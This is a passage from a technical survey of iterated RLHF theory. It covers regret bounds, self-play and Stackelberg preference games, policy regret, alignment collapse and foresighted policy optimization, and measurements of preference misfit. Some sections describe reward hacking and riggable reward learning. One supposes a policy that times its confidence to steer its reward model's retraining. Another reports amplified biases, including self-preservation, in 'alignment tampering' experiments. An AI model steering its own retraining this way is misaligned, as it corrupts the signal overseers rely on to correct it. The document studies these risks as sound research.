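and a bound on regret directly limits how often any rival can beat the averaged policy.

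For exponential weights, *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) gives a bound on total regret of

D/α + (α/2) · (sum of squared loss sizes)

where D is now the KL divergence of the rival from the starting policy. Subtracting one half from every win rate changes neither the updates nor the regret, and it leaves losses of size at most 1/2. The sum of squares is then at most T/4. The best step size is α = √(8D/T), and the average regret is at most

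√(D / 2T)

If the learner starts with equal weights on N options, D is at most ln N, which gives the textbook bound from the imitation game.

Keeping every rival with D = 20 nats below a 55 per cent win rate requires regret of at most 0.05, which takes 20 / (2 × 0.05²) = 4,000 rounds. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes 16,000 rounds.

Twenty nats is a realistic distance. It is the logarithm of 485 million, the earlier limit on the coverage constant of the best penalised policy at η = 10. Ye and colleagues cite an RLHF experiment by Anthropic researchers in which the average ratio between the trained and initial policies exceeded e^25, and also measured an average KL divergence of 456 nats between two sizes of Google's Gemma model.

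| Rival policy | D in nats | Rounds for a regret of 0.05 | Bound after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 samples from the start | at most 3 | 600 | 0.71 |
| Policy at the limit for η = 10 | 20 | 4,000 | 1.8 |
| A different model, at the Gemma distance | 456 | 91,000 | 8.7 |

A bound above 0.5 is uninformative, since no win rate exceeds 100 per cent. After three rounds, the theorem's bound is uninformative for all of these rivals. For D = 20, it becomes informative only after 40 rounds.

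Whether 4,000 rounds is practical depends on who or what labels the responses. It is impractical if people have to label fresh responses each round, but if a fixed preference model supplies the labels, a round can be one small policy update. At 4,000 rounds the best step size is 0.2, so each update raises the odds of a response that always beats the current policy by only 22 per cent relative to one that always loses. Training runs commonly make thousands of updates of modest size. But a gradient step on a neural network is not an exact exponential-weights update. And with a fixed preference model, the result is an approximate equilibrium for that model's preferences, so the policy can exploit the model's errors just as it can exploit a reward model's.

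### Faster rates under a model of cyclic preferences

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, count labels as well as policy updates. They describe each response by d known features, φ(y), and assume that

P(y ≻ y′) = μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′))

where μ is a fixed increasing function, such as the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. The unknown matrix Θ determines how the features of one response fare against those of another. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the two preference probabilities add up to one.

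Two features are enough to represent either a ranking or a cycle. If a response's features are its reward and the constant 1, a suitable Θ gives the difference between two responses' rewards, as in Bradley–Terry. If three responses are evenly spaced around a circle, the same kind of matrix makes each one beat the next, with about 70 per cent probability when μ is logistic and the circle has radius 1.

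In each round, the learner fits Θ to all past labels and computes the equilibrium of the fitted game. It draws one response from that equilibrium policy and the other from an exploration policy whose responses cover every direction in feature space. Regret adds up how far each policy falls short of one half against its worst opponent, after the penalties. Lee and colleagues prove that the shortfall in a round is proportional to the square of the error in Θ. Total regret is then of order

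η · d⁴ · (log T)² / C_min

where C_min measures how well the exploration policy covers the least-covered direction. When η is large, a second bound of order √T takes over.

The squared error had appeared in earlier analyses of the KL penalty, and Lee and colleagues show that any strongly convex penalty produces it. Their bound grows only linearly with η, whereas the bound that Wu and colleagues proved for greedy sampling with general preferences contains the factor e^(9η), which is about 8,100 at η = 1 and 530 billion at η = 3. Lee and colleagues get this improvement by assuming an exploration policy with good coverage, an assumption Wu and colleagues did not need.

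The regret bound grows at least as fast as d⁵, because C_min is at most 1/d. With ten well-spread features, η = 1 and all other constants set to 1, the average regret bound falls below one half only after about 50 million comparisons. Lee and colleagues also analyse a learner that collects all its labels first and then fits once. Its regret grows faster with T, as √T, but it avoids the factor d⁴ when Θ has a simple structure.

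These bounds assume that the bilinear formula is exactly right and that the learner can compute the equilibrium of the fitted game in every round. For a language model, that computation is itself a self-play problem, so the learner would have to run the thousands of updates from the previous calculation between one batch of labels and the next.

### Letting one policy answer second

Pásztor and colleagues replace simultaneous play with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits before the other moves. The Leader gives a response, and the Follower sees it and tries to give one that judges prefer.

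In the earlier example, the Follower responds to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The Leader therefore picks A, which loses by the smallest margin, since 40 per cent of judges still prefer it to C. Unlike π*, the Leader doesn't have to randomise, which is useful when people want consistent answers.

The simultaneous equilibrium's guarantee of one half applies only to rivals that choose their response without seeing the policy's. In the example, a rival that could see each response and pick the best reply would beat π* 65.5 per cent of the time and the Leader 60 per cent of the time.

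The Follower is useful when the judges' combined preferences form a cycle but each user has a clear favourite. If the three groups are equally large, two independent draws from π* include a given user's favourite 56 per cent of the time, and three draws include it 70 per cent of the time. A Leader's answer followed by one revision includes it 67 per cent of the time, and adding a second revision always covers all three options.

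In their main comparison, Pásztor and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for 1,000 gradient steps. The Leader tied with a policy trained toward the simultaneous equilibrium, winning 50.3 per cent of comparisons. The Follower beat that policy 59.4 per cent of the time and its own Leader 60.5 per cent. The judge was the preference model used in training, so the comparison shows that the method optimises its objective but not whether people would agree with the judge. The convergence guarantee for the idealised algorithm applies to averaged policies, as in the other games.

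### What an equilibrium is worth

At an exact equilibrium without KL penalties, judges prefer the policy's response at least half the time against any rival policy. This strong property doesn't require anyone to define a good response. But it concerns the judges' choices, so more rounds of play bring the policy closer to what they choose, even when they choose wrongly.

If 60 per cent of judges prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the equilibrium policy gives the wrong answer every time. The correct answer would lose 60 per cent of its comparisons with the wrong one, so a policy that ever gave it would win less than half the time against the equilibrium policy. In this case the game does no better than a reward model. More generally, if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the equilibrium policy gives the response with the highest reward, which is also what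 RLHF aims for. The game's target differs from RLHF's only where preferences don't fit a single score.

The guarantee against "any rival" is also weaker in practice, because the finite-round bounds cover rivals close to the starting model, and a much more capable model is usually far from it. INPO's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 42.6 per cent, so it still lost most comparisons with that rival, although the judge was GPT-4 Turbo itself and not the model that labelled the training data.

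In Pásztor and colleagues' larger experiment, revising answers raised approval but lowered correctness. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 35.0 per cent for the Leader's answers to 44.6 per cent for the Follower's revisions, but IFEval accuracy fell from 71.7 to 61.9 per cent. The untrained model's accuracy also fell when it was asked to revise an answer, from 67.5 to 59.9 per cent, so the self-play training probably didn't cause the drop. The training didn't prevent it either, because the judge compared pairs of responses and the payoff included no separate check of whether they followed the instructions.

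## The case against: the policy shapes the data that retrains its judge

Regret compares reward models only on the data that the loop produced, not on the data that another reward model would have led to. A learner can therefore have no regret on poor data that its own choices produced. The objection is more serious if training pushes the policy toward responses whose labels leave the reward model's errors in place, because retraining is supposed to correct those errors.

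### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the losses react to the learner. Let f_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the loss in round t after the decisions x_1 to x_t. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total loss with

min over y of Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y)

This is the loss of someone who secretly plays y while the opponent keeps reacting to the learner's real decisions. Nobody could achieve it. Policy regret replaces it with

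min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

which is what the learner would have paid by playing y from the start, with the opponent reacting to y.

A learner can lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose one decision always causes a loss of 1 in the next round, whatever the learner does in that round. Repeating that decision produces almost no regret, because every alternative would also have led to a loss of 1.

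No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. The proof uses an opponent that reacts only to the learner's first decision. If that decision is y, which the learner picks with probability p, the opponent assigns a loss of 1 in every later round; otherwise it assigns 0. Later decisions don't affect the loss, so ordinary regret is zero, but expected policy regret over T rounds is about pT. If the learner picks between two options with a fair coin, that is about 500 after 1,000 rounds.

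The result is better for opponents with a memory of m rounds, whose losses depend only on the current decision and the m before it. The learner holds each decision for a batch of τ rounds and passes the batch's average loss to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect older decisions. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) over J batches, policy regret is at most

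τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

When the learner chooses among k options and sees only the loss of the one it picked, the best τ gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). Cutting the average regret per round to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many rounds. With ten options and m = 1, the main term takes about 1.3 million rounds to fall below 0.1 per round.

Better algorithms can't improve this rate much. Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) that it is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) refines it by a logarithmic factor for learners that are penalized for changing their decision. According to *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013), seeing the loss of every option does not improve the learner's rate against opponents with memory.

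In RLHF, how long the memory lasts depends partly on which model developers start from when they train each policy. If they always start from the same reference model, each policy's responses depend only on the current reward model. If they continue from the previous policy, an early reward model can affect all later data. The responses may also change labellers' preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) measures such influence against how people's preferences would have evolved if the system had done nothing. If a loop's first responses permanently changed what labellers want, the loop would resemble the trap.

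Ordinary regret and policy regret can also conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes an opponent that responds to the learner's last two decisions. If they match, the opponent gives a reward of 1/2 for repeating them and 1 for switching. If they differ, it gives no reward. The best plan is never to switch, but this has an ordinary regret of 1/2 per round because switching always looks as if it would have earned 1. Any learner with low ordinary regret here earns almost nothing. The conflict disappears if both sides use no-regret algorithms whose choices barely change when the other side's last few moves change. That theorem covers players with fixed payoff tables, so it doesn't apply directly to RLHF. A reward model refitted on a growing pool changes more slowly over time, but a policy trained at a large tilt can still change sharply in response.

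### The policy as leader

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give the objection a specific mechanism by modeling retraining as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy commits first and the reward model then fits the data the policy generates. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) traces this order of moves to STA-RLHF, a method from 2024. Gauthier and colleagues add a calculation of what the policy gains by taking the reward model's response into account.

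Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ*(θ) the parameters of the reward model that retraining would produce from that policy's responses. If J(θ, φ) is the policy's average score minus the KL penalty, a policy that anticipates retraining maximises J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule, the gradient of this objective has two parts:

(change in J from θ, with φ held fixed) + (change in J from φ) · (change in φ* from θ)

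The first part is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part measures how the policy's responses change the next reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues call it parameter steering. Ordinary iterated RLHF leaves out the second part.

They rewrite the steering part with influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a response y to a prompt x, the influence on the reward model's parameters is

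I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the training loss on that response and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Let g be the direction in parameter space that raises the average score of the policy's responses fastest. Following the full gradient is then equivalent to ordinary policy training with the reward

r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

The second term gives a bonus to responses that would make the next reward model score the policy higher, and a penalty to responses that would make it score the policy lower.

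For example, suppose a reward model can't distinguish careful answers, worth 1 point, from careless ones, worth 0. If 60 per cent of the policy's answers are careful, a least-squares fit gives every answer a score of 0.6, and ordinary training favours neither kind. But each additional careful answer would raise the next reward model's scores, and each careless one would lower them. The steering term adds 0.4 to careful answers and subtracts 0.6 from careless ones, so the effective rewards equal the true values of 1 and 0.

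This works more generally for least-squares fits to numerical ratings, as long as training can freely adjust a constant added to every score. The errors of such a fit average to zero on its training data. If those data are the current policy's responses, their average score after retraining equals their average true reward, so a policy that maximises this score also maximises true reward. Foresight can therefore make up for a badly misspecified reward model.

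### How an error can lock in

Without the steering term, the policy moves toward whatever the current reward model overrates. Retraining may correct that error, but by then the policy may have moved to another region where the reward model is inaccurate. Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for cases where this cycle keeps the loop from reaching the outcome a foresighted policy would reach.

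In a simplified model, an error in the reward model can provably become permanent. A response is a vector y, the reward model scores it as w · y, and a penalty on the length of y replaces the KL penalty. The policy's best response is always a multiple of w. Developers then observe the true value of that response and adjust w to reduce the squared error. Because the adjustment is a multiple of y, and therefore of w, it can change the length of w but can't turn it. Every later response therefore lies on the line set by the first reward model.

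The loop then settles past the best point on that line. Under the formulas, with the settings of the 50-dimensional simulation and a typical draw of the starting weights, the best response on the line scores about 6 out of a possible 10, and the response where the loop settles scores about 3.9. Comparisons with other responses from a fixed source ν would help in this model, but keeping all the old data would not, because the old responses also lie on the line.

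### Foresighted policy optimization

The remedy Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to policy training. Computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a large network, so they consider only how training on a response would change that response's own score. For numerical ratings, this gives a penalty of

γ · (r(x, y) − r*(x, y)) · ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

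where γ sets its strength and the last factor measures how easily retraining can change the score. Overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it.

Nobody observes r*, so another version of the correction works without an oracle (a source of true preferences). It uses the change between the last two reward models. A drop in a response's score suggests that the earlier model overrated it, and the correction assumes that some of that error remains in the later model.

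In the main simulation, responses are points in a ten-dimensional space, and the true reward is a narrow peak worth 10 points. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. It trains for 4,000 rounds on a sliding buffer of the latest 50 samples, with five new ones per round. Across five random seeds, ordinary training first moved toward the peak and then drifted away, while FPO converged close to it. However, this version of FPO had access to the true reward, which gave its policy information that the ordinary policy never had.

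The language model test used Llama-3.2-1B as the policy and ran for 500 rounds of one prompt each. In each round the policy wrote eight answers and trained on the highest-scoring one, with or without the correction. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half |
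|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-aware FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| Oracle-free FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| Oracle-aware against oracle-free FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% | 63.1% |

The oracle-aware version clearly outperformed ordinary training, but it queried the oracle on all eight candidates, while ordinary training used the oracle only to label the selected one. The oracle was also a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and it favored text to which that model assigned high probability. Some of the gain may come from keeping the policy near its starting point, as a KL penalty does, and the selection rule included no explicit KL penalty for comparison.

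The oracle-free version is the fairer test, and its lead is small. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which also allows for the correction making things worse, would give about 0.057. Each version was trained only once, so the test doesn't measure how much results vary between runs.

### What the regret bound still covers

The bound for pooled refitting already allows the data to depend on the learner's policies. Its conclusion concerns the policies' true reward, and the two kinds of regret coincide for that measure as long as people's preferences stay fixed. A comparison policy then has the same value under r* whichever policies came before it, so performance regret already compares the learner with what would have happened if it had used that policy. The data's dependence on the learner's policies limits what the learner can find out,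 which is why the bound needs the fixed source ν that ordinary iterated RLHF lacks.

The simulated collapse also came from a learner that discards most of its data. By the end, its buffer held only 50 of the 20,000 samples collected, so refitting on it isn't follow-the-leader. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an example that shows how much discarding data can matter. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. Refitting on only the newest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1, with a squared loss of 1 in every round. If the learner starts at 0 and refits on all past outcomes, its prediction approaches one half. Its average loss over the first 100 rounds is 0.28, close to 0.25, the lowest any fixed prediction can achieve.

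Gauthier and colleagues ran a similar comparison in their simulation. Buffers of 1, 50 and 500 samples did not consistently prevent collapse, but keeping the full history allowed ordinary training to approach the true optimum. A larger reward model, with 256 units per layer, largely eliminated collapse even with the buffer of 50. Lack of capacity counts as modelling error in the regret argument, so the bound's either-or guarantee provides little assurance when the network is too small. But the small network also did well with the full history, so its size can't be the only cause of collapse, and forgetting must have contributed.

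Farina and Perdomo prove that if a learner's average regret is ε, then a random mixture of its models is ε-stable, meaning that no single model would have predicted better by more than ε on the data that the mixture produced. This holds however the models change the data. But neither stability nor optimality implies the other. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that people who deploy a model usually want the optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself.

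Minimising loss on data that it helps produce would be a strange goal for a reward model. A perfect reward model's log loss falls from 0.562 nats when 75 per cent of people agree on each pair to 0.056 when 99 per cent do. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by training the policy to produce pairs on which more people agree, without improving the responses. Stability is a reasonable aim for predicting preferences if the data include a source such as ν.

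These replies don't fully answer the objection, because regret still doesn't count the chance that other reward models would have led to responses that the class could fit much better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which reward functions learned online sometimes failed to train a fresh policy from a different random start. In the paper's own tests, repaired reward functions mostly trained fresh policies well, but in a glucose-monitoring task performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A reward function can thus be accurate on the behavior its own policy produced during training but unreliable on other behavior.

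Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of the same feedback in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. They prove that, under certain local conditions, a step that raises the policy's score also produces harder examples for the reward model, so exploitation generates the data that retraining needs. But one of those conditions, that optimising the policy exposes the reward model's errors, is the point in dispute. Their method raised average accuracy on six reward model benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3 per cent, but it uses no new human labels. The reward model grades the policy's responses by its own scores, so a response it confidently overrates counts as a good example.

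### Whether foresight always helps

A policy that takes retraining into account could also use it to obtain easier rewards. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would give the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, a child who maximises the eventual reward asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the learner's actions change which reward it can expect to learn. If the parents are sure to agree, the answer depends only on facts outside the child's control, and the process is uninfluenceable.

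Iterated RLHF comes close to being uninfluenceable if the class contains r* and the labels cover every relevant response, since the fit then approaches r* whatever the policy does. If the class is misspecified, the fit can depend on the policy's behaviour. In the earlier example of three answers with cyclic preferences, the fitted reward favours A or B depending on which pairs people compare, so a policy that anticipated the fit could determine which answer it favours by choosing those pairs.

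A policy that looks several rounds ahead could also sound confident only when it is right, wait until the reward model has learned to reward confidence in its last refit, and then sound confident all the time. Every label would be honest, and the reward model would have fitted its data well. The earlier argument for foresight doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the reward model scoring the policy was fitted to the policy's current behaviour.

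FPO doesn't plan over several rounds. For numerical ratings, its practical version always penalises overrated responses, but with pairwise labels it can reward them. Suppose a reward model with one parameter scores one response at −1 and another at −2, although people like them equally. Retraining might halve both scores, to −0.5 and −1. The gap shrinks, as it should, but the overrated response's score goes up, so FPO gives it a bonus.

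Short-sighted training has a safety advantage here. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) points out that if developers reward each action only by an evaluation of that action, the system gets no reward from later changes in users' preferences, so training doesn't favour causing them. The steering term weakens this protection because it rewards a response for its effect on future scores. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead recommends designing the learning process so that the agent's actions can't change its expected result.

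### Alignment tampering

A policy can distort its own retraining without any foresight. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give two kinds of answers when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". About half were good answers that mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor answers that didn't. They then ran ordinary RLHF on this model, with GPT-4.1 ranking four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness.

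The labels favoured the keyword only because it came with better answers. In 41.2 per cent of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained it, and in 0.12 per cent only the rejected one did. A survey of human labellers gave similar figures, 36.1 and 1.3 per cent. But the reward model learned to reward the keyword itself. When two answers had similar content, it scored the one with the keyword higher 76.9 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19 to nearly 100 per cent.

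Best-of-16 sampling raised the share from 20 to 60 per cent, and it also amplified nine more worrying biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation. When the biased answers were only slightly better than the others, the keyword's share still rose from 11 to 33 per cent, but it didn't rise when the two were about equally good.

Hahm and colleagues also tested a form of iterated RLHF close to pooled refitting. In each round they sampled answers to 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far, added the new pairs to all the earlier ones, fitted a new reward model and retrained from the initial policy. The second and third rounds amplified the bias about as fast as the first. The fourth amplified it more slowly, and only the fifth suppressed much of the amplification, but answer quality also improved more slowly in that round.

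The new labels did not reveal the mistake because nearly every answer contained the keyword by then. Most new pairs had it in both answers, so they gave no information about its value and only diluted the original pairs. If all the added pairs were like this, the misleading pairs would still make up about 14 per cent of the pool in the fifth round. In a separate test with other data, 5 per cent was enough to amplify the bias, so dilution can't be relied on to remove it.

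In terms of the regret bound, this is a failure of coverage. The reward model class can easily represent a preference for good answers without the keyword, but the policy almost never gives such answers, so a reward model that rewards the keyword fits the labels about as well as one that doesn't. Replacing the reward model is not enough either. Four independent reward models gave lower scores to answers with the keyword in matched pairs, but best-of-N sampling with them still increased the keyword's share because nearly all the good answers available contained it.

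Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. If it does, a fixed source ν that sometimes gives good answers without the keyword would provide the missing comparison. The labels would probably correct the reward model, since GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the keyword in 79.4 per cent of pairs with similar content.

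## Crux: what is guaranteed when no reward model fits human preferences

The bound for pooled refitting doesn't assume a correct reward model, so Kosoy's objection to bounds that assume an accurate model of people doesn't apply. But its guarantee is only as good as the best reward model in the class.

If no difference in reward exceeds 2 points and optimisation is perfect, the tightest version of the bound is roughly

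shortfall ≤ √(19 · c · (modelling error + average prediction regret))

where c is the coverage constant of the comparison policy. In the earlier case with c = 20 and a total excess loss of 0.005 nats, the bound was 1.4 points. If regret made up half of that excess, endless retraining would lower the bound only to about 1 point.

### An error that retraining leaves in place

Suppose that one in 1,000 responses from the fixed source ν contains a correct proof, and the rest contain plausible but wrong ones. Labellers check the proofs and value a correct one at 2 points more, but no reward model in the class can distinguish the two kinds, so the best one scores them equally. It predicts even odds where 88 per cent of people prefer the correct proof, which adds 0.33 nats of loss on each such comparison and 0.00033 nats on average.

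A learner that uses this model in every round has no regret, yet its policies fall about 2 points short of a policy that always gives correct proofs. For that policy, c = 1,000, so the bound is 2.5 points, about a quarter above the true shortfall. If correct proofs were ten times rarer, the modelling error would be ten times smaller and c ten times larger, so the bound would stay the same. The coverage constant therefore reflects a real risk, not just a loose proof.

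A refit can also pass over a good model. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study regression problems in which one function in the class is close to the truth everywhere. Suppose this function is off by 0.1 on every input, while a rival is exactly right on 96 per cent of the training data and off by 0.5 on the other 4 per cent. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, so if the rival's error were any lower, least squares would choose it, even with unlimited data. On the 4 per cent of inputs where the rival is wrong, its squared error is 0.25, 25 times that of the good function.

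The proposed remedy compares two candidate functions only on inputs where their predictions clearly differ. Many tiny gains on other inputs then can't offset a candidate's large errors, and the coverage constant no longer multiplies the error. However, the remedy requires a function that is nearly right everywhere, and the example with proofs has no such function.

### The fit depends on who produced the responses

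Suppose people prefer response A to B 60 per cent of the time, B to C 90 per cent of the time, and A to C 55 per cent of the time. We can score a response by its average win rate against responses sampled from some policy, counting a comparison with itself as one half.

| Share of A, B and C in the samples | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.455 |
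| One third each | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.585 | 0.53 | 0.175 |

A beats both B and C, but it outscores B only if C makes up less than two ninths of the samples. Otherwise, B's easy wins over C outweigh its losses to A.

A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the responses in the same order if both responses in each pair are sampled from the same policy and the model can give each response any score. Minimising the log loss makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its observed one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average. With the shares in the first row, the fitted reward puts B about 1.3 points above A and predicts that A will win 21 per cent of their comparisons, when A actually wins 60 per cent.

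Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general formula for this effect. The expected log loss is a constant plus the average misfit across pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. In the first row, only 6 per cent of the comparisons between different responses compare A with B. The fit can therefore have an excess loss of 0.36 nats on that pair but only 0.03 nats on average.

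As a result, two loops with the same labellers and the same class of reward models could both have zero regret and still rank A and B in opposite orders.

### Which preferences escape

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this dependence for identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains a policy to raise its average win rate against sampled responses, minus a KL penalty. The paper examines whether one round of training with a uniform reference policy has three properties.

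- A response that beats every other response gets the highest probability.
- Every member of the smallest group whose members all beat all outsiders gets a higher probability than any outsider.
- If majority preferences form a ranking, the probabilities follow it.

No fixed sampling distribution guarantees any of these for all possible preferences. If developers can choose the distribution to suit the preferences, they can always obtain the first two, for instance by sampling C less often in the example. For some preferences, no distribution achieves the third, even though those preferences form a ranking. Depending on the sampling, the best response can also end up in any position except last.

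The exception is when preferences are strongly transitive, in which case IPO preserves the ranking under every sampling distribution. Strong transitivity means that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C, whichever is more frequent. In the example, A would have to beat C at least 90 per cent of the time. Many formulas besides Bradley–Terry imply strong transitivity, so using the wrong curve to turn score differences into probabilities needn't change the ranking.

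According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a reward that agrees with every majority preference exists if and only if those preferences are transitive. Even when such a reward exists, as it does for A, B and C, minimising the log loss can select one that disagrees with some majority.

If preferences form a cycle, no true reward r* exists, so the bound must use a different measure of performance. The log-odds that people prefer one response to another can replace the true reward difference, because no step of the proof requires those log-odds to come from scores. The bound then limits the average log-odds that people prefer the comparison policy's responses to those of the trained policies. Any reward model class has some modelling error if the data compare all the responses in the cycle.

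### Low test error and a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that if a reward model's expected test error is low enough, the policy trained on it will have low regret, meaning a small shortfall in true reward. But it also proves that for any fixed level of test error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

The coverage constant, c, explains how both can be true. The bound guarantees a shortfall of at most half a point only if the excess loss is below about 0.013/c nats. Fixing the data source and the comparison policy fixes c, so if c is finite, a small enough excess loss gives this guarantee. But a developer who first chooses an excess loss of 0.0001 nats doesn't get the guarantee when c is above about 130.

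The paper also finds that regularising the policy, as RLHF does, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in a million samples, and the reward model overrates it by 2 points. This error adds less than a millionth of a nat to the average test loss. But at η = 10, KL-penalised training multiplies the response's odds by 485 million, so it makes up 99.8 per cent of the policy's output.

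Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2025) that the KL penalty is too weak because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities. If the policy makes a response a million times more likely than the reference does, the penalty for giving that response is only about 14 nats. Their method adds a penalty on the ratio itself, which is a million. Its guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy, provided that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

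Retraining can also correct overrated responses once people label them, but it still needs ν to supply good responses that the reward model underrates.

### How far real preferences depart from the formula

In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where every model had a single score. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), but the misfit was only about 0.0009 nats per vote after correction for noise.

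If the modelling error for individual responses were that small, the bound with no regret would be 0.19 points at c = 2 and 0.59 points at c = 20. But the error could easily be larger, because Xing gave each language model its own score, whereas a reward model has to score responses it has never seen. The votes also combine many prompts and people, which can create or hide cycles. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer may take more attention.

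Limited attention can produce labels that no reward model fits, even when people agree about what is good. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a label equal the true difference in value multiplied by how well the labeller notices it. If people easily see that C is worse than B but have trouble comparing A with either, B can get the highest fitted reward even though A wins every majority vote. A nearly even split can therefore mean either that the responses are about equally good or that the difference is large but hard to see.

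Disagreement between groups is another source of error. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared two pools of annotators who judged the same items. The two pools disagreed substantially about individual items but ranked six language models identically, so agreement on such a ranking is poor evidence that a reward model can score individual responses for both groups.

Cleaning the data can make the misfit look smaller. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes preference cycles to near ties, subjective tasks and conflicting groups of annotators. Its pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that create cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. This may improve training, but a test on labels cleaned the same way would understate how far the reward model is from the original preferences.

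Replacing people with AI labellers doesn't guarantee a better fit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of strong transitivity for every language model and dataset it tested.

### Measuring the modelling error

In principle, two labels per pair are enough to separate misfit from ordinary disagreement among people. Let p be the share of people who prefer the first response and p̂ the reward model's prediction. Let L₁ and L₂ be the labels of two randomly chosen people, with 1 for a vote in favour of the first response and 0 otherwise. Then

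average of (p̂ − L₁)(p̂ − L₂) = (p̂ − p)²

because the two people's individual deviations from p are independent and cancel on average.

Detecting a typical error of five percentage points (about 0.005 nats near even odds) at two standard errors takes about 80,000 labels if two people label each pair of responses. If ten people label each pair, it takes about 9,000, because ten labels give 45 pairwise products. However, those 9,000 labels cover only about 900 pairs, and the figure assumes that the misfit doesn't vary much between them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several annotations per comparison, but developers need such labels on responses from their own ν and current policies.

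Developers can estimate modelling error by fitting a single reward model to the labels from all rounds and applying this test to held-out pairs. The result also includes error from limited data and imperfect training. If a larger network does better on the same pairs, the smaller model class caused some of the error.

No network can remove misfit caused by a cycle in the log-odds. For any reward, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. In the example they are 0.41, 2.20 and −0.20, which add up to 2.4. The sum can differ from zero even when the majority preferences have no cycle.

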